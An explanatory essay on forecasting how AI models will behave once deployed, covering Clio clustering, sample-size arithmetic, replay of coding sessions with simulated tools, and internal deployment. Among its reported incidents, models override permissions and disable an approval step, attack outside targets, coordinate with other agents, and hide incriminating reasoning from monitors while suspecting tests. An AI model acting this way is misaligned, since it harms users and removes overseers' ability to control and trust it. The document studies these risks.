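Once thousands of people are using a model, nobody can read all of their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to summarise them. A language model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Other software turns the answers into vectors and groups those that lie close together. A language model then titles each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad headings such as writing assistance down to specific tasks. Analysts explore the result on a map, which can show how fast each group is growing.

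Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it put 94% in the right category. This mainly shows that Clio can sort conversations into topics chosen in advance. It does not show how reliably an analyst would notice a small, entirely new group of conversations.

After Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic looked for surprises by running Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but they do not name any unexpected use the run revealed. The clearer successes they report involve abuse. In the search-engine spam case, no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and the pattern became visible only when Clio grouped similar requests from many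 accounts.

Clio builds its groups from the conversations rather than from a fixed list of categories. But its grouping method, k-means, assigns every conversation to the nearest of a set number of groups, even if it fits none of them. Conversations from a few hundred people who hand over their accounts may therefore end up under "professional emails".

- It can mix equal samples from before and after the release and group them together. If a group contains 15 old conversations and 240 new ones, somebody should look at it. A new tax deadline could produce the same pattern, so the numbers alone are not enough.
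- It can keep the old groups and measure how far each new conversation lies from the nearest one. Suppose that 1% of old conversations lay beyond a certain distance and that 1.8% of new ones do. The extra 0.8% is a first rough estimate of m, the share of new use, and the developer can group the distant conversations separately.
- It can change the question. If the summary says only that the user wanted emails to late payers, it hides the fact that the agent chose the recipients and sent the messages while the user was out. Asking which tools the model used and who approved its actions would bring this out.

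Privacy rules limit what such a system can reveal. Clio normally drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, because a small group might identify someone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how such summaries can leak private information, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Anthropic doesn't apply these minimums in its safety investigations, and it restricts the results to a few authorised staff. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and can't prove that something is absent.

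### How many users and conversations are enough

A short calculation shows how large a limited release has to be. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 will pursue a certain use and that the testers are a random sample of future users. The chance that one tester does not pursue it is 0.9999, and the chance that none of n testers does is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the use at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

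n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The developer therefore needs about 30,000 testers. With 1,000, the chance of seeing the use is about 10%. A use this rare can still matter, because it would involve 70,000 people in a service with 700 million users.

The developer can also easily overlook a single case, so it may notice the use only after several people have tried it. The table shows how many testers the developer would then need, again to have a 95% probability of noticing the use.

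| Testers who must pursue the use | Testers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 30,000 |
| 10 | About 157,000 |
| 50 | About 622,000 |

The last row is for a system that drops groups of fewer than 50 conversations, if each of these people has one such conversation. All three figures apply only if people take up the use during the test. If only a fifth of them do, the developer needs five times as many testers.

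OpenAI has made a similar calculation for conversations. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in real use, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate. They planned to audit about 700,000 conversations and assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each kind.

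The threshold is higher than 10 in 700,000, because at that rate the sample would contain fewer than 10 cases almost half the time. To have only a 0.5% chance of falling short, a kind of misbehaviour has to be common enough to produce about 20 cases on average:

20 / 700,000 ≈ 0.0029%

This is about 1 conversation in 35,000. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted.

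The result is weak evidence about new uses because the audit looked for faults in the model's replies and would have missed a new use in which the model behaved well. The assumption of perfect recognition is also optimistic. If an audit recognises only a quarter of the cases and 10 recognised cases are still required, the threshold rises to about 0.011%. Williams and colleagues describe their one retrospective success, with calculator hacking, as limited evidence because that fault was relatively common. The audit also could not detect anything that started after the third week.

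Counting conversations can also hide a use that many people share. Suppose that everyone has 30 conversations a month, and 1 user in 10,000 uses one of them to hand over the accounts, which makes this use 1 conversation in 300,000. A sample of 700,000 conversations would contain two or three examples. Even if 70,000 people did it, the use would be less than an eighth as common as OpenAI's threshold requires.

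### Returning new uses to the simulator

When an audit of a replay reveals a new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues add it to their list and write grading instructions for it before they make a forecast. Adding a new use takes more work. For Ilse's accounts, the developer has to build a test mailbox with invoices and a bank statement, and a grader that checks which messages the agent sent as well as what it wrote. The developer also has to give some simulated users the goal of finishing the accounts and decide how often that goal should come up.

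A limited release can supply conversations that the old records lack, such as those in which an assistant already had access to a mailbox. If testers consent, the developer can replay these conversations, whose earlier replies come from the candidate model instead of an older one. However, the developer should not treat the testers' habits as typical. If the first people to give the assistant access to their accounts wrote careful instructions, the simulator also needs users who write "do the books" and leave, particularly since simulated customers have tended to be more cooperative than real ones.

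The uses that testers reveal also let the developer check its earlier lists. Suppose testers reveal 12 new uses, and the generated lists already contained 9 of them. The developer then has some reason to think that its lists include about three quarters of the uses that appear early. It can examine the other three to find out why all the lists missed them. If each of the three needed two apps at once, for example, the next list should start from pairs of apps.

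### Withdrawing a forecast

A developer should decide before the limited release what would make it withdraw a forecast, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain surprises away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a replay forecasts 20 serious failures per 100,000 replies, and the developer has said it will not release a model with more than 50. In the limited release, 30 of 10,000 replies belong to a new use. The developer tests the candidate model on 100 examples of that use, and it fails on 5.

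The best estimate is now 0.997 × 20 + 0.003 × 5,000 ≈ 35 failures per 100,000 replies, which is still acceptable. But the new use's share of replies and its failure rate were both estimated from small samples. The share could plausibly be 0.43% and the failure rate 11%, which would bring the total to about 67. The developer should withdraw the claim that the rate is below 50 and test more examples. If the candidate fails in 50 of 1,000 examples, the upper estimate for the failure rate falls to about 6.5% and the total to about 48. Combining the two upper estimates is cautious, since the share and the failure rate are unlikely to both be that high.

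A developer should withdraw its forecast when the product's affordances change, even if there have been no failures. If OpenAI let Dots send messages during background work, results from when they could only read would no longer cover that work. The developer might still keep part of the forecast, such as a replay of ordinary letters, if it says that the result applies only to ordinary letters and stops presenting the number as a forecast for the whole product.

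The forecast also needs an end date, since a low failure rate in March does not justify skipping the check in June. At each check, the developer can group the latest conversations, look for uses its tests do not cover, and renew or withdraw the forecast.

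## Relying on simulation when a model is used only inside its developer

A limited release normally leads to a general one, which gives the developer fresh records from the public, but some models may never be released generally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to keep a growing number of them internal, possibly for as long as they are in service. One reason is that a company can use such a model to speed up its own research without revealing the model to competitors.

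A developer that uses its newest models only internally still has to forecast how the next one will behave, but its records of public use come from the last model it released. Even a conversation from yesterday may involve an assistant several generations behind the candidate model, and the user may never have asked for the things that only later models can do well.

Sessions from the developer's own staff are up to date, but they come from a small group of experts who do similar work and know how models fail. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more affordances. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and a model may be able to read private code, start training runs or call other AI systems. Replaying these sessions may forecast next month's internal use fairly well. It is a poor guide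 to how Ilse would use the model, and reweighting the sessions won't help if nobody in the sample resembles her.

Kwon and Casper also point out that internal systems can change continuously, because no customer needs a stable version. A before-and-after comparison then has no natural starting date, so the developer has to pick one and freeze its forecast on that day.

### How quickly records age

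A developer can express the age of its records as a loss of reach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. If it doubles every d months, a model that is a months older has this fraction of the newer model's reach:

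2^(−a/d)

If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, records from a model six months older than the internal one show a model that could handle tasks only about a third as long (2^(−1.5) ≈ 0.35). At three times that pace, the fraction is less than a twentieth (2^(−4.5) ≈ 0.044). If the internal model can do a job that takes a person eight hours, the older model could do one that takes a little under three hours in the first case and about 21 minutes in the second.

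| Age gap between the models | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Three times as fast as that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 84% | 59% |
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 21% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 4% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% | 0.2% |

The seven-month column uses METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025. The last column assumes a hypothetical future in which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic has reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with Claude Mythos Preview (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). Models won't necessarily improve four times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the trend will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable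 share of computing spending.

The measurements are also uncertain. METR notes that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks, and that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers public models, so outsiders can't look up the time horizon of an unreleased model.

The length of task a model can complete is only a rough proxy for new uses. Connecting a model to Ilse's mailbox can create a new use overnight without changing that length, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long may still be used to write the same letters. At a pace of one doubling every four months, the two-year-old WildChat conversations were six doublings out of date, yet they still gave useful forecasts for ordinary chat. Counting doublings probably gives a better warning of outdated data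 for delegated work, where people hand over larger jobs as models become able to finish them.

### Replaying employees' coding sessions

Williams and colleagues tested replay on this kind of work using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex with GPT-5.4. They sampled the sessions at random from those for which they had the complete state of the code, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each.

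The last turn of a chat is a single answer, but in a coding session it can be a long series of tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones. The researchers could not restore every outside system to its earlier state, and they did not want to run an unreleased model on live systems, where it could do the damage they were trying to forecast. So they had a second model, GPT-5.4, imitate the tools. When GPT-5.5 made a call, GPT-5.4 wrote the result the real tool would plausibly have returned.

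They gave the imitator four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get the identical result, including any error that had occurred at the time
- a copy of the code as it stood then, in which the imitator could run commands and report what happened
- a searchable collection of calls and results from other sessions, which showed what each tool's output usually looks like
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

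To measure realism, they showed another copy of GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a session, in random order, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

A win rate near 50% shows that the results looked right to this judge, but not that they were correct. Suppose GPT-5.5 checks whether a customer's record exists before deleting it. The imitator can write a plausible reply saying that the record exists when the real database would have returned nothing, and the session will then continue in a way that would never have occurred. The judge was also the same model as the imitator, and a stronger judge might have noticed more.

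A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4 on its own sessions. It misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, so the simulated tools did not seem to distort the rates much. This tests environment error for a model whose behaviour was already recorded. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5, but no later outcomes to compare them with.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path. If both models open the same file, the imitator can copy the recorded contents. If GPT-5.5 instead queries a service that GPT-5.4 never used, the imitator has to invent a response and keep every later result consistent with it. The copy of the code still helps with anything that runs inside it. But a better model will often be better because it works differently, so the recordings are least useful in the sessions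 where a developer most needs them.

### The simulation for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI repeated the exercise before releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, each with at least one tool call. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last turn of every task, and an automatic monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

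| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks rated 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks rated 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that mentions a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious flags, though the counts are small enough that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Neither model received a 4. In a later replay of 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol had 66 serious flags and GPT-6 Sol, another new model, had 42.

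OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the public, reports that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags, but leaves out how often it suspected a test. The several models in the original sessions suspected one only 0.76% of the time. Astra may be more suspicious than earlier models, or it may have noticed something odd about the imitated tools. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated ending for the real one 42.6% of the time.

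More worryingly, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, so some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, so it could compare the forecast with what it observed there, but the same monitoring problem would affect both figures.

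OpenAI treats the result as evidence about internal risk and warns against reading it as a direct measure of safety outside the company, because the two kinds of use differ. That seems right. In one flagged case, an employee asked for a helper that would check the code every hour and fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the approval step before scheduling it. Astra might do the same if Ilse asked for help with her invoices, but the replay can't show how often that would happen or whether she would notice.

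### When the users are AI agents

With the hourly helper, an AI agent will give a model its instructions from then on. This removes one of the main difficulties of simulation, because the developer has a copy of that agent and can run it again.

For example, one agent might plan a piece of research, hand parts of it to a coding model and check the results. Before upgrading the coding model, the developer can connect the planning agent to the new model and see whether it starts to hand over larger parts or check less. If the upgrade will replace both, the developer can run the new pair together. The developer doesn't have to guess how patient or polite the planning agent is, and can repeat the run a thousand times.

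A simulation can also run faster than real time. OpenAI reran some of its tests for its Dots agents in simulated time, giving the model a deadline and tools to check the time and wait. An agent could complete a month of bookkeeping this way without the developer waiting a month.

Running agents one at a time can still miss what they do together. Kwon and Casper warn that several connected systems can behave in ways that none of them would alone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems attacked the company Hugging Face and coordinated with each other. When OpenAI later gave GPT-5.6 Sol similar problems, 43% of the sampled attempts included speculation about other agents and how to reach them, compared with under 4% for Astra. According to the system card, staff also noticed during internal testing that agents working for the same user in Codex had been communicating,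 but none of the card's measurements cover this. To forecast such behaviour, a developer has to run many agents at once with the files and message channels they would share, which requires imitating or rebuilding more of that environment.

People also still decide what the agents are used for. A planning agent can show how it will divide up a research project, but someone in the finance department decides whether to use it for the accounts as well.

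Frequent upgrades make each forecast easier. If a model's reach doubles every four months, a monthly upgrade multiplies it by about 1.2, while an upgrade after six months multiplies it by 2.8. The developer can also check each forecast and collect new sessions before making the next one. However, even a small improvement can be enough for many users to start trusting a model with a new job. The short steps also don't help the public, because people who receive the model after six months of internal upgrades get the whole improvement at once.

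### Responses that only outsiders can give

Whether this is enough depends on what the developer wants to forecast. If the model will be used only inside the company, the company's staff and agents are the right users to study. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that a company controls this environment and knows its users, so it can accept fewer safeguards. Criminals can misuse the model only if they steal it or someone inside the company helps them.

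Internal sessions leave out most of the people who matter if the model will eventually be released, or if the company wants to know how its work will affect the world. Suppose Ilse's assistant starts sending payment reminders. Her customers may set up their own agents to dispute them, fraudsters may send convincing imitations, and her bank may start asking for proof that a person approved each transfer. A rival bookkeeping service may copy the feature and drop the approval step to make it faster. Each response changes what Ilse asks for next. Employees could play these roles, but only the ones they had thought of. Staff whose model refuses nothing would also be unlikely to develop personas like those that users wrote to get around ChatGPT's rules.

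Most published arguments favour more contact with outsiders. Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently extrapolate the uses and risks of a hidden system from public evidence. Kwon and Casper point out that a public release brings user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors without anyone having to ask the company. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) goes further, arguing that developing human-level AI in secret would make both loss of control and concentration of power more likely.

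Inviting in a few outsiders recovers some of this. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation for Astra based on incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Other models imitated all the tools, and Astra was given a hard hacking exercise with internet access apparently left on by accident. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. The scenario was deliberately difficult and Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so these figures don't predict how often it would do this in ordinary use. The replay of 54,218 everyday coding tasks had produced nothing at the highest level of severity,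 but it was very unlikely to have included a situation like this one.

To judge an internal forecast, outsiders also need to know who the users were. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to disclose which tasks internal models do, whether they run for seconds or days without human steering, how many employees have access and how senior they are, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies could publish summaries and give the sensitive details to auditors and regulators. A developer that relies on replay should also disclose the age of the model behind its newest public conversations, so that readers can judge how far the public's habits lag behind the model under test.
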